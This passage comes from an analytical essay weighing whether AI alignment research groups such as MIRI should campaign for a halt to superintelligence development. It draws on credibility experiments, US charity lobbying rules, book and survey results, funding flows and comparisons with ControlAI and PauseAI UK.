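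President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins fits this prediction uncomfortably well. But the damage Landau-Taylor describes came from people who wanted someone to build superintelligence safely. Much of it came through conferences, donations and a supply of trained researchers, which organizations that do only technical work also provide. A campaigner who asks every country to stop sends a different message from one who says the right people must get there first. Landau-Taylor mainly criticizes regulation meant to "buy time" without a plan for using it. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal to wait for enhanced humans unworkable, but concedes it would at least help if its premises were true.

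### What experiments on scientists suggest

Social scientists have tested whether the public loses trust in experts who take sides. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults. Each person read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, which ranged from plain information to support for particular policies, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six posts, including one in favour of limiting carbon dioxide from power plants, did no harm to the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a call for more nuclear power plants.

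So the public seems to tolerate advocacy in general but react to particular proposals. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested other subjects, including flu and marijuana, and found that recommending a solution sometimes raised a scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. A halt, like nuclear power, is drastic and unfamiliar, but the polls suggest it is more popular.

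Kotcher's sample also had only about 200 people for each post, so a comparison between two posts could easily miss a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). One Facebook post is also a much milder test than years of campaigning. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results, but in a comment quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), he warned that they did not give scientists a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

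Party politics is far more dangerous to an organization's credibility. Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump. The table shows how news of the endorsement changed their trust, in standard deviations.

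| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Only the first of the four gains among Biden supporters was statistically significant. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would fall by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were also 38% less likely to request an article from *Nature* about whether vaccines worked against new variants. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

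A separate experiment with 3,700 Americans suggests that the effect isn't limited to *Nature*. Participants rated invented academics with different political posts, and found the neutral academics most credible. The more strongly the posts leaned left or right, the less participants trusted the academics and their research.

A halt is a policy rather than a candidate, so Kotcher's experiment is the closer match as long as neither party adopts the idea. If one did, Zhang's results would become relevant. Zhang also found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure of one. By that logic, MIRI would lose little more credibility by calling for a halt again, because everyone who knows MIRI expects it to. A research group with no history of campaigning would be taking a bigger risk.

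### Who still listens?

Officials don't appear to have shut out groups that ask for a halt since 2024. MIRI was invited to the Senate before it announced its new strategy, but ControlAI, which has always presented itself as a campaign, has since gained the support of dozens of British parliamentarians and reached congressional offices in both American parties. Expert support has also held up. Yoshua Bengio signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the second.

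An organization can have access to legislators without having the government's trust. When Burnham needed technical advice, he turned to the AI Security Institute, which doesn't campaign for a ban. A prime minister would probably rely on the government's own experts in any case, so his choice is at most weak evidence that ministers discount campaigners.

Large funders have been less enthusiastic about campaigns for a halt. PauseAI has run on a small budget, while Coefficient Giving has committed far more to Resolution's research. The difference in funding could reflect a loss of credibility, a belief that research does more good, or the fact that most grantmakers in the field know how to judge research.

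Opinion on superintelligence does not yet split cleanly by party. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 statement, and several Republican senators lead on AI safety. The American ban bill is more partisan. Its leading sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are both well to the left, and the president they would have to persuade talks about winning. Zhang's results suggest that an alignment organization should be careful about publicly backing the bill while its leading sponsors come from one side. Even in the new Congress, a ban would need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Republican senators and their voters are the people most likely to stop listening to an organization that backs the bill.

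### Damage to the rest of the field

Some of the harm may fall on people who never campaigned. The March 2023 letter gathered over 30,000 signatures but drew heartfelt criticism from many people in AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as a sign of an emerging identity conflict between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those more worried about powerful future systems. Researchers on either side could lose potential allies in such a conflict even if they hadn't signed anything.

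Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and disagree about whether it helps or harms the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, on animal rights, participants read about one group and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, poured blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence.

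| What was radical about the first group | Average support for the first group | Average support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Its tactics | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| Its goal | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | Barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.15 |

Radical tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. The effect was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and a second experiment, on the climate movement, found an effect of the same size. A radical goal reduced support for the group that held it about twice as much as radical tactics did, but it neither helped nor clearly harmed the moderates.

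MIRI has a radical goal but uses peaceful methods, such as publishing books and briefing officials. These results suggest that its demand would make MIRI itself less popular but leave groups that ask for testing or transparency largely unaffected. However, Simpson and colleagues note that people who read about two groups in quick succession may be especially likely to contrast them, whereas people who hear about the groups weeks apart may lump them together. The participants were also members of the public, and a minister or an AI company may react differently.

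In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell 15–25% as much as their trust in *Nature*, although only *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. If a campaigner's mistake hurt alignment researchers in the same proportion, each researcher would lose much less trust than the campaigner, but there are many more researchers, so their combined loss could still be large.

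For the pessimist in the earlier comparison, one person's year of campaigning loses its advantage if it reduces the field's output by about 1.1 researcher-years. In a field of 600 researchers, that is a drop of about 0.2%, which could happen if, for example, companies became slightly less willing to share their models. Twenty campaigners would lose their advantage if together they made the field nearly 4% less effective. Nobody has measured such an effect, but a large one is unlikely because grants for alignment research grew while campaigning got louder.

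The loss of credibility may be greatest for people who work closely with the campaigners. Shlegeris came to doubt whether MIRI's governance researchers should work there. He thought the book had influenced the public less than he had hoped, so the attention Yudkowsky's name brought was less likely to make up for its disadvantages. A MIRI employee replied that many of the team see a halt as the best hope and would be unhappy working on anything else, and that other employers don't really support research based on that view. Technical governance research is useful both to officials who oppose a halt and to those who want one, so MIRI has an unusually strong reason to keep it free of disputes about the book.

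### What silence costs

Saying nothing also affects what people believe. Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, address people who join AI companies to make them safer but would privately prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They want these people to say so publicly, even if they keep their jobs, because otherwise nobody can tell how many insiders share the concern, and people who join for other reasons can claim the same noble motive. Leahy and Gabe call it lying when safety researchers conceal their views to keep ties with AI companies and seem reasonable to politicians.

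A Google DeepMind researcher disagreed in the discussion under the essay. The researcher thought a ban was politically unachievable, and expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce its author's influence inside the company. The researcher also thought an employee who said something inflammatory on a podcast would probably lose permission to give interviews. The researcher preferred internal memos, and would have been shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies said that everyone, including their own employer, should shut down.

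An advocate of a ban answered that companies admit AI is risky, but their staff rarely add that they would like everyone, including themselves, to be stopped. Several elected officials had noticed this omission, the advocate said, and policymakers who look to scientists for a signal conclude that the scientists have things under control. The DeepMind researcher conceded that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from the researcher's own interviews, but thought the risk was worth taking.

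The consequences of speaking openly vary by employer. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote in the same discussion that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and that saying such things inside the company had not done them much harm. The July 2026 letter had far more than 50 signatures, but it asked only for tools to slow development later, so it doesn't show that the DeepMind researcher was wrong about how many would call for a stop.

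Speaking too early is also risky. One signatory of the 2023 letter later thought it a bit premature, and feared that early calls for a pause would use up political will that a later call might need. Soares's forecast shows how this could happen even to someone who turns out to be right. If the chance of extinction is 50% over ten years and the same each year, humanity still has an 81% chance of surviving the first three years, so surviving them is only weak evidence against the forecast. But a senator who remembers only the word "extinction" may treat those three years as strong evidence that the forecast was wrong.

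One of the essay's authors replied that experts can say they would prefer a coordinated stop without claiming that now is the time for it. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk set no deadline, and campaigners can still quote it. A nonprofit can make such a statement more easily than an AI company's employees can, because its researchers don't need a corporate press office's permission to give further interviews.

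## Is a research organization the right body to campaign?

A research group can announce in an afternoon that it would prefer a halt, but a campaign takes years and needs people who can get appointments with legislators, explain the danger in ordinary language and keep in touch afterwards. Even if the next dollar is best spent on campaigning, an organization that has spent most of its money on mathematics may not be the best one to run the campaign.

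### Comparative advantage

An organization has a comparative advantage in a task if it would give up less of its other valuable work to do the task than another organization would. It doesn't have to be the best at the task. Suppose a campaign group and a research group each have ten employees.

| What one employee achieves in a year | Campaign group | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers persuaded, if campaigning | 12 | 3 |
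| Useful results, if doing research | 4 | 3 |

The research group is worse at both jobs, but it gives up only one persuaded lawmaker for each research result it produces, while the campaign group gives up three. If both groups split their staff evenly between the two jobs, together they persuade 75 lawmakers and produce 35 results. If the research group does only research, it produces 30 results. The campaign group can produce the other five in one and a quarter working years and spend the remaining eight and three quarters campaigning, which persuades 105 lawmakers. This division of work produces the same amount of research as the even split and persuades 30 more lawmakers.

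The research group should stick to research as long as a result is worth more than one persuaded lawmaker. If it is worth less, both groups should campaign, whatever their comparative advantage. By 2023, MIRI had come to roughly the view that its own alignment research was worth less than campaigning.

But an organization can reach that view without becoming a campaign group. Its staff can resign and join one, and its donors can fund one instead. To justify campaigning under its own name, a research organization needs something that campaigners can't easily hire or buy.

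### What MIRI brought and what it lacked

MIRI had worked on alignment for about twenty years when it turned to campaigning, whereas ControlAI began only in October 2023. If a legislator asks why researchers don't just solve the problem, Soares and Yudkowsky can answer from experience. They can also be blunt because they don't work for a company that sells AI. Miotti and colleagues cite a remark by Anthropic's head of growth that the company constantly adjusts its communications to make them "softer".

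Its authors could also reach audiences that most campaigners could not. In 2026 Soares was one of six panellists in a public debate on AI hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. MIRI reports that Tyson closed the debate by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence.

MIRI lacked campaign staff. It had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to a forum post by Roko, and it spent much of 2024 hiring and training people and moving to a larger office. When MIRI published a status report that December, a reader complained that it gave barely any details of the year's work and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. An employee replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up", and that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper request for money.

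By the end of 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI still wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked and someone to maintain relationships with allies (MIRI, 2025). Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers handled most of the meetings with policymakers on top of their other work.

The main product of MIRI's new strategy, a book, came out twenty months after MIRI announced the change. That is a long time for an organization that thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year or two. The delay is no reason for MIRI to stop campaigning now, because it has already passed. But a research group that made the same change today would face a similar delay, and might not have a working campaign before 2028.

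### How much may a charity lobby?

MIRI's tax status also limits its work in Washington, as one of its employees told Roko. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), the usual form for an American charity, so it may not take part in election campaigns and may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

Under the default rule, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a limit that is hard to define. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its tax exemption and owe 5% of its lobbying costs in tax. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe another 5%, according to the IRS, the US tax authority.

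A charity can choose a clearer rule, called the expenditure test, by filing a one-page form. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limits. If a charity spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its work, it can spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. MIRI's median forecast for its 2026 spending was $8 million. If all of that counts, its limit under this test is

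$225,000 + 5% × ($8,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $550,000

This is just under 7% of the budget. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that at most a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to act on legislation. For MIRI that would be $137,500. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption if its average lobbying spending over four years exceeds one and a half times either limit.

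The allowance has to cover salaries and a share of overheads. If a lobbyist costs $250,000 a year in total, $550,000 pays for two. ControlAI had only about one person briefing Congress during the five months in which it met 18 members and more than 90 congressional offices, so MIRI could probably have done as much within its limit.

The limit matters more to an organization that wants to grow, because it never exceeds $1 million. A charity with a $50 million annual budget could spend only 2% of it on lobbying. With the same budget, ControlAI plans to hire about 18 people to brief Congress and another six or so for state legislatures. It can do this because its American arm is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type that can lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The drawback is that gifts to it aren't tax-deductible.

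Much of what MIRI does isn't lobbying in the legal sense. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a message to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act, for example by giving them a legislator's phone number. An email asking readers to phone their senators in support of the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore count, but an interview in which Soares warns of extinction doesn't.

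Research can take a side without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Technical advice is also exempt if a government body or committee has asked for it in writing. A conversation with an official outside the legislature counts as lobbying only if its main purpose is to influence legislation. MIRI could therefore probably spend far more than $550,000 explaining to a president's advisers how inspectors might monitor AI chips. If those advisers matter more to achieving a halt than individual members of Congress do, the law restricts MIRI less than it would a group trying to pass a bill.

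### How many minds did the book change?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list. That rank compares its sales with those of other books that week and doesn't measure how many copies it sold. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. By summer 2026 it was available in seven other languages, and MIRI expected a Mandarin edition later that year.

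Some journalists called the book a must-read and others dismissed it. According to Harvard Law School's event notice *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it on their lists of the best books of 2025, and speakers cited it in the US Congress and the House of Lords. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. They may have said so partly out of politeness, though, and MIRI itself says it remains to be seen how much of this will lead to action.

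The best measurement of persuasion covers a single evening, a Harvard book talk in March where Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. About 180 people were present, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

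The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The effect depended on how much people already knew. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments.

| How familiar people were with the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
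|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, but they made up less than a fifth of the sample. Nearly half of respondents had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts. A talk with this title attracts many people it is least likely to persuade. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means little.

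Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the survey. People answered the second time just after hearing the case for alarm, so some may have felt they ought to sound more worried, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted. It also had no question about a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 70% might want every country to stop, or might want their own country to develop advanced AI first and do it carefully. MIRI could learn more by asking about both options at the next talk and writing to the same people three months later.

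Miotti and colleagues call the book excellent but describe this kind of work as "artisanal". It depends on exceptional people and luck, and MIRI can't repeat it just by spending more. The book's success is therefore a poor guide to how much MIRI's next communications employee will add, since that person will mostly help others use what Soares and Yudkowsky have already written.

### A third use for technical staff

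Technical governance research lets an organization support a halt without asking its researchers to become campaigners. MIRI's team first asked broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. It has since moved on to details, including what governments could do at different levels of political will and how to verify how a chip is used in a way its owner can't tamper with. Besides the draft agreement and the workshop papers, the team has answered governments' requests for comment and joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In late 2025 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board invited Aaron Scher to speak about verification.

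Campaigners already rely on research organizations for detailed policy work. PauseAI UK writes that detailed policy proposals are not its comparative advantage, so it generally leaves draft treaties and enforcement mechanisms to organizations such as MIRI. Much of this work also falls outside the lobbying limit, because it consists of analysis or of advice that a government requested.

In the earlier model, governance research can raise both h, the chance of a halt, and t, the chance of a good outcome if a halt happens. Better enforcement raises t, but raising t adds little while a halt is unlikely. With h at 5%, raising t by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the overall chance of a good outcome, a tenth of what a unit of campaigning adds on the pessimist's estimates. To match campaigning, the same unit of governance research would also have to raise h by 0.09 percentage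 points, nearly as much as a unit of campaigning would.

Governance research might help bring about a halt if governments want one but don't believe anyone could enforce it, but a better inspection scheme won't persuade governments that don't want a halt. Lack of political will looks like the larger obstacle in Washington at the moment, since the president talks about winning the race. A serious warning shot could quickly make enforcement the main problem, and officials would then need enforcement plans that had already been designed. Governance research is partly a way to prepare for that, and a few skilled people may be enough to do it.

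Campaigning doesn't suit every researcher. Someone who has spent ten years on Löb's theorem may have no advantage in chip security or arms control. MIRI started its governance team with Thiergart and Barnett and later parted with its agent foundations theorists, so the change redirected its reputation and money more than its existing staff. A group of engineers and experimenters would probably find the move easier.

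MIRI has moved so far toward campaigning that its 2026 budget forecast allotted more to outreach ($3.2 million) than to research ($2.3 million). Most of the research money was for governance, and the rest of the budget was for operations.

### Would the money have paid for research?

When MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025, it had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and did not know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund campaigning. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, for a total of $3.4 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the money roughly tripled its reserves.

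If these gifts would otherwise have gone to alignment research, one downside of MIRI's campaigning is that some of that research went unfunded. Donors who had supported MIRI before gave about $1.1 million in December, or 62% of the money from individuals that month. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to alignment research, it is only 7% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in total.

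Moskovitz's gift matters far more, and it probably didn't displace much research. His fortune is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution up to $160 million for alignment theory. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it gave another $22.7 million in October to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Good research proposals did not depend on the $10 million that went to MIRI. If the field is short of skilled people rather than money, as The Counterfactual argues, MIRI's use of talented staff takes more away from research than its use of donations does.

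The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $1.6 million is a harder case. It is about twenty times the grant AFFINE's project received through the same fund in 2025. Small foundational groups rely on one such grant after another, so losing a fraction of that sum could have hurt them.

Other campaigners may have lost more than researchers did. Moskovitz's gift alone was more than 16 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and its parent organization could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. After it published an appeal, individuals gave about £5,000. Donors who specifically want to fund lobbying also get little of it from MIRI, because each additional dollar MIRI spends raises the amount it is allowed to spend on lobbying by only five cents.

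### Groups built to campaign

The three organizations do such different work that a simple cost per result would be misleading, but comparing them shows what each is good at.

| | MIRI | ControlAI | PauseAI UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 7 in communications, plus a governance team | Fewer than 15 in 2025 | A small staff and many volunteers |
| Yearly spending | $7.1 million in 2025 | Small, by its own description | About £100,000 |
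| Main method | Books, interviews and technical papers | Briefing lawmakers one by one | Protests and local volunteers |
| Results | A bestseller, a draft agreement and expert testimony | 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, and over 110 supporters in the UK Parliament | A letter signed by 63 UK politicians, and a march of about 300 people |

ControlAI runs its campaign much as a company runs its sales, counting how many lawmakers it briefs, how many then support its statement and how many go on to mention extinction or superintelligence in public. It says it got its results with "remarkably junior staff". In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

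This is strong evidence against asking alignment researchers to arrange meetings with legislators, because people who are much easier to find can do it well. The Canadian campaign also helped bring about parliamentary hearings on AI. ControlAI's employee created the opportunity, and Bourgon testified as the head of MIRI, which had worked on the problem for more than two decades.

ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign, but its statement asks for binding regulation, not a ban. Miotti and colleagues write that clear metrics keep staff from fooling themselves about their progress. These metrics track whether an employee is collecting signatures but not whether a signature makes a halt more likely, and staff who have to raise the count may concentrate on the lawmakers who are easiest to convince. One reader of *$50 million a year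 for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the forum version of ControlAI's plan, asked for evidence that its earlier forecasts had been accurate, since the 10% came mostly from gut feeling.

PauseAI UK is much cheaper, and its plan depends on its protests growing. It estimates very roughly that attendance has doubled every seven months, and it imagines a march of a million people forcing the prime minister to open negotiations. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February 2026 to a million at the end of 2032. And half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. The plan therefore needs either advanced AI to be many years away or a shock that brings people onto the streets much faster.

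Connor Leahy brought his technical background to campaigning by changing jobs. He founded the alignment company Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* lists him as its chief executive until 2026. He is now the US director of ControlAI, and Alfour is a co-author of its $50 million plan. ControlAI gained a spokesman who had built language models, and it already had a method, trained staff and the legal freedom to lobby.

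Other alignment organizations could make this kind of move easier by offering a year's leave to researchers who want to campaign. They could also send experts to the hearings that campaigners arrange. Building their own campaign makes more sense if they already employ someone with an audience like Yudkowsky's, and very few do.
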